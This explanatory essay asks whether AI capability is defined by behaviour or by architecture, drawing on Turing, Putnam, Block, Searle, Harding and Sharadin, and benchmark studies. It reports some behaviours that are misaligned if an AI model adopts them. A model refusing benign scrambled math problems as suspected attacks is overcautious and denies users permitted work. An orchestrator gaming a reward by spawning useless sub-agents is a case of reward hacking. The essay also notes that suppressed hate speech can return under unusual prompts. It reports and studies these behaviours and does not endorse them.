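# Should an AI system's capabilities be defined by its behaviour or by its architecture?

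## What does it mean to define an AI system by its behaviour or by its architecture?

AI systems are commonly described by their behaviour or by their architecture. Behaviour includes which questions a system answers correctly, which programs it can write and how often it fails. Architecture means the parts that make up the system and the way information passes between them. Systems with different architectures can do the same job equally well. For example, one neural network (a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training) may multiply two numbers on its own. Another may pass the numbers to a calculator program and copy out the result. Whether the two networks have the same capability depends on whether capability is defined by behaviour or by architecture.

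### Capability, architecture and the equivalence claim

A capability is what a system can do reliably under stated conditions, not what it did once. A single correct answer may be luck, as when a program that prints random digits happens to print the right product of two numbers. When a good model gives a wrong answer, the cause may be unstable generation, an ambiguous question or an error in the script that reads the answer. For that reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The paper groups test items that share the same conditions into "capability slices" and equates capability with a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices.

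*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of probability. P(q) is the chance that a model solves question q within a fixed computing budget. If P(q) is at least some threshold δ, the model has the capability. If P(q) is below a vanishingly small ε, success is effectively impossible. If P(q) is between ε and δ, the model sometimes gets the question right. Somebody has to choose δ, and people who choose different values will disagree about what a model can do even when they have the same record of its answers.

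Older engineering usage is close to this. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), a capability is a fine-grained specification of the behaviours that people expect of a model, and a failure rate measures how far the model meets it. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, describes a model from human testing that represents capability as a list of skills, each present or absent. For example, solving 3 + 4 − 1 takes addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills gets it right except for the odd slip, and someone without them gets it right only by a lucky guess. The examiner still infers the skills from the answers, even though the model seems to describe what is inside the test-taker.

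An AI system's architecture can be monolithic, with one trained network doing the whole task, or modular, with parts that do distinct jobs and that an engineer can change or remove separately. Much of the technical literature calls modular designs that combine models with other software "compound AI systems". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system mathematically as a graph. Each node performs an operation, such as running a language model, searching a database or calling a tool, and each edge carries one node's output to another node's input. An edge can be open for some queries and shut for others, so a system whose parts never change may still send different queries along different routes.

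In practice, Lee and colleagues measure such a system by its behaviour. They define improvement as a higher average score over the system's answers, and the score depends only on those answers. They treat the graph as something to rearrange until the answers get better.

The equivalence claim turns this practice into a thesis that systems which perform a task equally reliably are equally capable of it, whatever their architecture. Applying the claim requires fixing the task (the inputs and what counts as a right answer) and the background conditions (everything the tester sets up around the model, such as the prompt, the sampling method and the tools allowed). The claim doesn't imply that the systems are equally good at other tasks or cost the same to run. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026)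 built modular systems for object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning. These came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of monolithic systems, while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. Under the equivalence claim, the difference in accuracy still makes the modular and monolithic systems slightly unequal in capability.

### Four ways to multiply

Take the product 4,732 × 5,816, which is 27,521,312. Suppose that four systems each get 99% of such products right on the same test of four-digit pairs. (The equal scores are a stipulation, so that only the construction differs.)

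- A dense network uses all its parameters on every input. The digits go in, pass through the network's layers as lists of numbers, and the digits of the product come out one at a time, with no written working.
- A mixture of experts also turns digits into digits inside one network, but at each step a router picks a few of its many sub-networks to do the work. Most of the parameters sit idle for any given digit.
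- A planner model splits the job among worker models. It asks four of them to multiply 4,732 by 5,000, by 800, by 10 and by 6, gets back 23,660,000, 3,785,600, 47,320 and 28,392, and adds these up.
- A model with a calculator writes the multiplication as a command. The program around the model runs the calculator and puts the result into the model's context, the text it has before it when it produces its next output, and the model copies the number into its answer.

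Researchers know a fair amount about how a dense network can multiply numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analysed a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that multiplies four-digit numbers. In 4,732 × 5,816, for example, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on 7 × 6, 3 × 1 and 2 × 8, which add up to 61, plus a carry of 2 from the columns to the right. The total is 63, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 6. To work this out, the network has to combine digits that are far apart in the text. It does so in two stages, in a way fairly similar to the method children learn at school. Its first layer combines one digit from each number at a time and stores information about their product at various positions along the text. Its second layer retrieves the stored products needed for the current digit.

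The same experiments show the risk of inferring a capability from an architecture. A two-layer network got 100% of the products right. Its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, and the researchers removed these a few at a time until only the question and the answer remained. A network that saw only questions and answers from the start got less than 1% right, and enlarging it to twelve layers did not help. When the researchers instead added a training signal that made the network predict the running sum, it reached perfect accuracy without seeing written steps. So while the equivalence claim says that different architectures can give equal capability, these results show that the same kind of network may have a capability or lack it almost entirely, depending on its training.

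They also show why the claim has to specify a task. The failing network soon learned the last two digits of the product and the leading one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four middle digits. If the task is "give the last two digits", it is about as capable as the network that succeeded. Bai and colleagues report that an earlier team's network of two billion parameters levelled off at 95%, and whether that network "can multiply" also depends on the threshold one sets.

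Confident claims about what an architecture can never do deserve some suspicion. Gravara and colleagues include precise computation among the operations that single models cannot perform reliably, "regardless of their size". The two-layer network is a narrow counterexample. It is also often hard to tell from a system's answers which design produced them. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that multiply correctly may be using a tool.

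As the example shows, "equally reliably" is ambiguous, because two systems can both score 99% and fail on different questions. The dense network might fail on products with long runs of carries, while the model with the calculator might occasionally miscopy a digit. Read loosely, the equivalence claim requires only equal average scores, but a strict reading requires the same chance of success on each question, or at least on each group of similar questions. The strict version is much easier to defend, but few pairs of real systems would satisfy it.

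### One product can contain all four designs

The four systems are more clear-cut than any on the market. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes the model as a mixture of experts that activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time and can also operate the tools of a computer terminal. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion are active for any one token (a short piece of text). One of the model's 93 layers is dense.

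The model also runs in teams. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a service, currently running on Kimi K3, that coordinates up to 300 sub-agents and makes more than 4,000 tool calls on a single task. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Agent overview*, mobile app users choose between K3 and K3 Swarm with a button. One product therefore combines a dense layer, a mixture of experts, tools and a team of models, so there is no good answer to which of the four designs it "really" is.

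A list of parts also doesn't settle how a system works on a given day. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the January 2026 announcement of an earlier model, explains how the company trained the orchestrator that splits a task among sub-agents. A common failure in training was "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator had sub-agents available but ran everything through a single agent. The system then worked as one model alone, despite its multi-agent architecture. The developers had to add a reward for creating sub-agents and a second reward for completing subtasks, because an orchestrator can earn the first by creating sub-agents that have nothing useful to do.

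Capability can also change while the architecture stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, is Kimi K3 with extensive further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

### Capability, process and understanding

People who argue about such systems often mix up three questions: what the system can do, how it does it, and whether it understands anything or deserves to be called intelligent. The equivalence claim is only about the first.

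A pocket calculator multiplies four-digit numbers more reliably than any person, and its designers know exactly how it does so, but hardly anyone thinks it understands multiplication. Knowing the process doesn't settle whether a neural network understands multiplication either. Bai and colleagues found stored partial products inside their transformer. Readers who accept both this finding and the transformer's 100% score may still disagree about what it understands. One may take the partial products as a sign that the network has grasped what multiplication is, while another may point out that a pupil can follow the school method by rote.

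"It only calls a calculator, so it can't really multiply" is an inference from process to capability, and "it gets 99% right, so it understands arithmetic" is an inference from capability to understanding. Either might be a good inference, but each needs an argument, which people usually leave out in conversation. Technical definitions sometimes omit it too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sets a threshold and adds that a model which passes it "possesses the intrinsic features required" to solve the question. That is plausible for a network working alone, but when a model uses a calculator, some of what the question requires is outside the model, and the inference fails unless "the model" means the whole system, calculator included.

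### What hangs on the answer

The difference between the two definitions matters most obviously for claims about general AI. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, without tools and 56.0% with them. Someone who judges by behaviour can accept both scores as the capabilities of two different systems, while someone who counts only the network's own work will quote the lower one. The two can agree on every fact in the model card and still disagree about whether AI has reached the level of human experts in every field.

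Fair comparison is harder than it looks for a related reason. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system: the model, its environment, the person or institution that gives it authority, and the harness, which is the program that prompts the model, runs its tools and keeps its notes. A change of harness can change the score with no change in the model. Moonshot AI's own comparisons bear this out in part. In several coding tests the company ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. Where the card gives Kimi K3's score in two harnesses, though, the difference is small: 67.5 against 67.3 on one coding test, 72.9 against 73.7 on another. Tools made a difference of 12.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Which background conditions matter, and how much, is something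 to measure case by case. (A fair comparison should also ask how much computing each side used.)

Safety testers face the same choice with more at stake. If they examine the bare model, they may miss what it can do once a customer connects it to tools and gives it passwords. Testers who examine the finished product may credit the model with good behaviour that comes from a separate part, such as a guardrail, which Gravara and colleagues describe as a filter that checks inputs or outputs independently of the model. Two systems might refuse the same dangerous requests equally often, one because of its training and the other because of a filter that somebody can switch off.

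The systems may also differ in how far they can be trusted on new inputs. The four multiplying systems tie on four-digit numbers. Suppose a user gives them five-digit numbers. This is a small case of distribution shift, a change between the inputs on which a system was tested and those it later receives. The calculator program will multiply these just as well, but the dense network may have learned something that works only at the length it was trained on. A defender of the equivalence claim can fairly reply that five-digit multiplication is a different task, with a capability of its own. But the user still has to decide whether to believe the answer, using only the four-digit test and some knowledge of how the system works.

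## Why might behaviour alone settle what a system can do?

On the behavioural view, a multiplying program's capability is just what the program does. Knowing how it works may help a user predict what it will do with five-digit numbers, but its workings are not part of the capability. Philosophers and computer scientists developed this view, and the objections to it, mostly while arguing about whether machines can think. Capability is a more modest notion than thought, so an argument against defining thought by behaviour may not work against defining capability that way.

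### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The interrogator can't see or hear the players, and so must judge them only by their answers.

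Turing let engineers build the machine in almost any way, including by largely experimental methods that leave them unable to describe properly how it works. This fits today's neural networks fairly well. He did restrict the game to digital computers, but argued that the restriction matters little. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can reproduce the responses of any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, so an interrogator couldn't tell the copy from the original. That is probably the simplest argument for the equivalence claim. If one machine gives every response that another would give, to every input and just as fast, it is hard to name anything that only one of them can do.

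Turing's imitation game is a poor test of capability because it rewards resemblance to a person. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the correct sum at once would be easy to identify as a machine. A tester who wants to know whether a system can add can count its correct answers instead. Turing also saw that a machine might think very differently from us and so lose the game, which is why he claimed that winning was sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

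### Capabilities before processes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues applied Turing's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), they review nine earlier definitions and draw six principles from them. The first is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI needn't think or understand as people do, and needn't be conscious. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They focus on what it can do, because that is easier to measure and matters more for the effects AI will have.

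The appeal to measurement is practical and may not last. Morris and colleagues accept in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may matter to later definitions of AGI. The appeal to effects is stronger, because a bank that loses its customers' passwords to an AI system suffers the same loss whether the system was one network or a team of models.

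Morris and colleagues' own ranking doesn't fully follow the principle. It runs from Level 0, "No AI", to Level 5, "Superhuman", which includes systems that outperform every human at a task, such as the chess program Stockfish. A calculator also outperforms every human at its task, yet they put calculator software at Level 0, along with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes small jobs to paid human workers. Judged by results alone, Mechanical Turk would rank as remarkably general. The obvious reason for excluding it is that people do the work, which is a fact about what is inside the system. This doesn't undermine the equivalence claim, because its defenders can grant that the word "AI" partly describes how a system is built, so that a calculator may be as good at multiplication as any AI without being one.

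### Octopuses, pain and functionalism

Philosophers of mind have a more general argument against tying a mental state to one kind of construction. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If so, any mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial that feels pain must be in that same state. Putnam admits that evolution might have produced the same state many times, as it produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals. But the theory has to hold for every psychological state, so it is false if hunger, say, has a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation, because different physical states can realise one kind of mental state.

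Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each output. An organism is in pain when it receives inputs that play a certain role in this table, roughly those that signal bodily damage and that the organism strongly disvalues. Such proposals grew into functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the view that a mental state's type depends on its role in the system and not on its internal constitution.

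This supports the equivalence claim only in part. Functionalists think that the material doesn't matter, so a silicon chip could in principle have the same thoughts as a brain. But they think the organisation does matter, and organisation is roughly what architecture means. Putnam rejected the theory that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways. Two animals with all their motor nerves cut behave identically, since neither can move, but if one has also lost its pain fibres, only the other feels pain. He also added an architectural condition that a creature that feels pain can't be divisible into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires, because he didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single creature in pain.

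Whether two systems that multiply share an organisation depends on how finely one describes them. Putnam allows one system to fit many different tables of rules. A perfect dense network and a perfect model with a calculator have the same organisation if the table lists only the question as input and the product as output, but not if it includes the intermediate steps. There is good reason to want the finer description for pain, because pain is an inner state that explains why an animal winces, but it is less clear that a capability has to explain anything.

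### Block's lookup table

In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a very simple machine could pass Turing's test if it had an astronomically large table of possible conversations. The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first gave the strongest version of the behavioural view, in which intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Because this definition requires only the capacity, people who are paralysed or who choose to play dumb still count as intelligent.

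Block then imagines programmers who write down every possible conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make those remarks convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks again, and repeats the process until the hour is up.

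In Block's view, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the cleverness in its replies comes from its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a position he calls psychologism. Psychologism rules out only certain kinds of processing, so Martians with very different psychological mechanisms than ours could be fully intelligent.

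A table for multiplication is easier to picture. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, from 1,000 to 9,999, so a complete table of their products has 9,000 × 9,000 = 81 million entries. With eight digits per entry and one byte per digit, the table takes up about 650 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. To multiply 4,732 by 5,816, this machine looks up row 4,732 and column 5,816 and finds 27,521,312. It never makes a mistake, so it does better than the dense network and the other three systems, which score 99%.

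The table has the capability because it reliably gives the right product, and Block's argument gives no reason to deny this. His conversation machine is a counterexample to the behavioural definition only because it can respond sensibly and still isn't intelligent, and he states plainly that it has this capacity. He also separates capacity from intelligence in people. Someone who memorised replies in Chinese but understood only English could have a capacity to respond intelligently, although the intelligence would be somebody else's.

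A critic who says the table doesn't really multiply is right if "multiply" means carrying out a procedure, but that objection is about process rather than capability. Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) Block describes as a direct attack on psychologism, held that brittleness is merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. This kind of account seems about right for capability, though it seems to leave too much out when applied to pain. Philosophers still disagree over how to spell out what a thing would do under the relevant conditions.

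Two of Block's other examples are harder for a behavioural definition to handle. A two-way radio gives sensible replies when a clever person is at the other end, but Block denies that the radio has the capacity to make them, because the person thinks them up only after hearing the questions. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Crediting either the radio or Jones with the capability would be a mistake, but a tester can discover this from behaviour by changing the conditions. The performance stops if somebody switches off the far radio or gives Jones only one opponent, whereas the lookup machine keeps answering without its programmer.

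Ben-Yami (2005) disputes Block's conclusion even for intelligence, arguing in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it is unintelligent.

### The size of the table

The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine, and his own calculation supports this. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

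Multiplication tables grow quickly as well. There are 9 × 10¹¹ twelve-digit numbers, so a table of their products needs about 8 × 10²³ entries. At 24 bytes each, these would fill roughly a trillion disks of 20 terabytes. The method taught in school needs only the 100 products of single digits and some instructions for carrying and adding, and it works for numbers of any length. The method is a compressed form of the table, in the sense that it takes up very little room and can reproduce every entry.

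Block answers that feasibility doesn't matter, because the behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. He also suggests that the tapes could fit inside a human head if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. He then considers an amended definition, which requires a system to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the search for an answer. Block thinks this amendment gives up the behavioural definition, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that human minds may only postpone such an explosion long enough to get by, in which case a strict reading of the amendment would make people unintelligent.

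This seems right as a point about definitions, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber concedes it in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, a questioner becomes almost certain of something by asking unpredictable questions. Shieber argues that, on very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a machine that passes Turing's test gives statistical, though not logical, proof that it has a general capacity for sensible conversation and isn't relying on memorised answers. His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), uses the age of the universe and the time that communication takes to limit how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation. His blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds.

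Multiplying twelve-digit numbers is an example of how a tester can learn what kind of system produced the answers from the answers alone. Suppose somebody has stored the products of 10¹⁵ pairs of these numbers, which takes 24,000 terabytes. There are 8.1 × 10²³ possible pairs, so the chance that a randomly chosen one is in the table is about one in 800 million. A single correct answer to a random question is therefore strong evidence that the system isn't just reading from the table, and two or three leave no serious doubt. The tester can then conclude that the system contains something far more compact than a list.

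A perfect score on four-digit products doesn't show whether a system uses a lookup table or the multiplication rule, because the whole table fits on a phone. This is a problem for someone who wants to use the score as evidence of intelligence or understanding, but not for a defender of the equivalence claim, who need only claim that the table and the rule are equally capable of multiplying four-digit numbers.

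### The Chinese room and the systems reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that he doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

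People continue to disagree about who wins this exchange. For capability there is much less to disagree about, because the story stipulates that the room can answer questions in Chinese. The man can't do it without the book, so the ability belongs to the whole and not to him. Once he has memorised the rules, he can do it by himself. On Searle's account he still lacks understanding, but he has gained a capability that he didn't have before. (Whether the book might already have been part of his mind, as Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued about a notebook, is another matter.)

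In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues allow for the same possibility in AI. They describe "distributed systems", in which understanding need not reside in any one part, such as a language model and the person who prompts it, taken as a unit. The planner and its four workers are a simpler case, because the team multiplied 4,732 by 5,816 without any one member doing the whole multiplication.

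### All possible inputs and the inputs on a test

In these arguments, "behaviour" includes far more than anyone observes. Block's machine must be able to answer anything the interrogator might have typed. If two systems give the same output for every possible input to a task, there is little room for their capability at it to differ. A test score is much weaker evidence. If a test always uses the same 1,000 products of four-digit numbers, a table with 1,000 entries scores 100% on it but has no answer for the other 80,999,000. Nobody would say that this table can multiply four-digit numbers, and the behavioural view doesn't imply that it can.

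Fresh random questions help a good deal. If a system gets 1,000 randomly chosen four-digit products right, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of all 81 million such products. But that still allows for up to about 243,000 failures, which may all be of one kind, such as products with long runs of carries.

Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores the distances observed after one second, two seconds and so on, while EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air friction. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, although LOOK-UP covers a narrower range of cases. Chen and colleagues ask which system better understands falling objects, and show that two scientists could agree on all the facts and still give different answers. It is easier to say which system is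 more capable once the task is specified. LOOK-UP is better at the questions on the test, but EQUATION may well be better at predicting falls of any duration, since it gives about 30.6 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds and a table of whole seconds has no entry for that time.

A tester can check a system's four-digit multiplication on every possible input. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, which take less than a day at 1,000 pairs a second. Checking every pair of twelve-digit numbers would take about 26 million years, even at a billion pairs a second. People still rightly trust ordinary calculator programs with numbers that long, because engineers know the procedure such a program follows and can prove that it always gives the right product. So even if a capability consists only of behaviour, the best evidence for most of that behaviour comes from examining how the system works.

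## When does success at a task show that a system has the ability?

A good score is not always evidence of a capability, as we saw with the table of 1,000 stored products. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a way to tell when it is. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. Most of the paper is about what "trying" could mean for a program that may have no intentions.

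### Luck, poor lighting and memorised vases

Harding and Sharadin start with a method that is plainly too simple, which is to ask the model one question under one set of background conditions and credit it with the capability if it answers correctly. They use the method's faults to work out what a better account needs.

One problem with inferring ability from success is that the system may have been lucky. If Kevin says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, and he correctly identifies a single forgery, he may have guessed. An extreme example is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer that any language model has ever given. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one of which is "57", it would begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right number about once in 100,000 attempts. The first requirement is therefore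 reliability, though how much is needed depends on the capability. If the worry is hate speech, a single situation in which a model produces it may matter.

Published scores can make a model look more reliable than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90% on corrected versions of several physics tests under pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right. A model that solves each problem only half the time would score about 94% on that measure (1 − 0.5⁴). The paper recommends the average over the four attempts as a better guide to reliability.

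Kevin may also fail despite having the ability, because he is distracted or the light is bad. Harding and Sharadin borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. The same language model performs better or worse depending on the prompt, the sampling method and how a program splits the text into tokens. A faulty test can also hide competence. The physics paper's experts found errors in all six tests they audited, and concluded that published scores had substantially understated what the models could do.

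Their last requirement is non-coincidence. Kevin might be right about every vase he examines and still be unable to detect forgeries. He might have memorised their labels, or he might be sorting the vases by wear when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries.

### The orthodox analysis

The orthodox analysis, as Harding and Sharadin call it, meets the first two requirements. It holds that a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the model reliably succeeds across the task's questions. They think most people in machine learning work with this idea, usually without stating it. The analysis correctly allows that Kevin has the ability even if he fails in bad lighting, since he would succeed in a brighter room. But it also counts the Kevin who memorised the vases as having the ability, because he is right about them every time.

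A defender of the orthodox analysis can reply that the task should include vases Kevin has never seen, and that he would fail on those. This seems right, and Harding and Sharadin come close to agreeing. They write in a footnote that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. (The complete table of 81 million products passes for the same reason.) They also allow for abilities specific to a setting, so an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has seen could sensibly employ him. Memorisation defeats the orthodox analysis when people apply it to a fixed test, as they mostly do.

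Even a wide range of questions can fail to show that a model has an ability. The prompt is one of the background conditions, and Harding and Sharadin let a tester turn questions into prompts by any rule. Suppose the rule puts the answer in the prompt, so that the model reads "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" and then "The answer is 58. What is 24 + 34?". A model that can only copy will get every sum right under these conditions, including sums that no one has written down before, so the orthodox analysis implies that it can add. Avoiding this conclusion requires taking into account what the model is doing when it succeeds.

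### Trying to add 23 and 34

Philosophers have long suggested that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. G. E. Moore defended a version of this view in the early twentieth century, and Harding and Sharadin adapt it to AI models. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across the task's questions, the model succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, but their account doesn't depend on whether a model really tries in the way a person does.

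A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, which suggests a test. An output counts as directed at a task if it changes when a tester alters something in the input that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34".

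Their two counterexamples are prompts that produce "57" for the wrong reason. The table gives the replies expected from a model that follows its instructions.

| Prompt | Reply to 23 + 34 | Reply when 24 replaces 23 | Reply when "plus" replaces "+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| The question, after an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| The question, after an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57, by luck | any number from 50 to 60 | any number from 50 to 60 |

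The model that always outputs 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. The model that picks at random fails because rewording the question usually changes its answer. It has a one in eleven chance of repeating 57 after one rewording, so a tester should try several. With three rewordings, the chance that it repeats 57 every time is one in 1,331. The test also works on prompts with planted answers, provided the tester changes the number in the question and leaves the planted answer alone.

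A model can pass the test with wrong answers. One that answers 56 to 23 + 34 however the question is worded, and 57 to 24 + 34, is adding, but its answers are one too low.

However, a model that multiplied the numbers would also pass this test for trying to add. It would answer 782, then 816 when 24 replaced 23, and 782 again after a rewording. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking for changes where the rival explanations predict different answers. Changing the problem to 22 + 35 would work here, because the sum is still 57 but the product falls to 770. This also means that a "relevant" change must alter the right answer, because a perfect adder gives 57 both times. The tester needs some idea of what else the model might be doing, and can easily miss a possibility.

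### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure. For two-digit addition it would go like this:

1. Decide what counts as the task and as success, and write many questions, say 100 sums.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions. One might be the bare question, another the question after some worked examples, and a third a request to show the working.
3. Put every question to the model under each set of conditions.
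4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to every answer. Throw away the answers that fail it.
5. See whether there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. If there is, it has the capability. If no such set exists, it lacks it.

Suppose that under the best conditions the model refuses 10 of the 100 sums and gets 88 of the others right, for an ordinary score of 88%. A refusal is worded the same whatever the numbers are, so step 4 excludes the refusals. That leaves 88 successes in 90 attempts, or about 98%. A finding that a model lacks a capability is always more provisional than a finding that it has one, because nobody can try every prompt.

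Refusals can greatly lower a model's score. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from a mathematics competition in 13 ways that kept the answer the same, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag through a grid, and usually told the models how to decode them. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Claude refused most of the prompts that scrambled individual symbols, and the researchers suggest that its safety filters may have classified them as attacks. Treating the 52% loss as a lack of mathematical ability would confuse performance with competence. But excluding the refusals leaves few attempts at those prompts, and so little evidence either way. Harding and Sharadin also want testers to use only changes that a model could meet where people will use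 it, and very few people write algebra in a zigzag.

Discarding answers that fail the test for trying can hide a lack of ability. Suppose a model adds correctly when there is nothing to carry from the units column and guesses at random when there is. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so the model guesses on 45% of sums. Most of those guesses fail the test for trying, so the model gets a nearly perfect score on the remaining answers. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model that tries only on a narrow range of questions, but they give no figure for how narrow is too narrow. A tester could at least publish the share of discarded answers next to the score.

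Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain what happens when developers train a model on human ratings to stop it producing hate speech. In their view, the training mostly changes how often the model tries, and the ability survives, which is why an unusual prompt can bring the hate speech back. If no prompt could ever do so, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Critics raised this problem against conditional analyses of human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin respond with an optional amendment, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it.

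The protocol also affects the equivalence claim, because if two models get the same prompt and one scores higher, the prompt may simply have suited it better. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model's results under the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is really trying. For them, the line between a model's own settings and its conditions is partly a matter of convention, and it becomes contentious when the settings include tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same division and counts tools and the computing budget among the conditions.

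### BERT's shortcuts and more recent models

Researchers were changing inputs in this way before Harding and Sharadin gave a philosophical reason for it. Harding and Sharadin's main example is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. BERT, an early transformer, did well on the standard test, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that it and three other models were using shortcuts. The models might assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause inside it. These shortcuts usually work. In the training data, 2,158 examples fitted the first shortcut and only 261 went against it.

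The researchers then wrote thousands of sentence pairs on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge", though both sentences use the same words. BERT always answered that the first sentence implied the second, so it got 0% of these swaps right, where guessing would have got 50%. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

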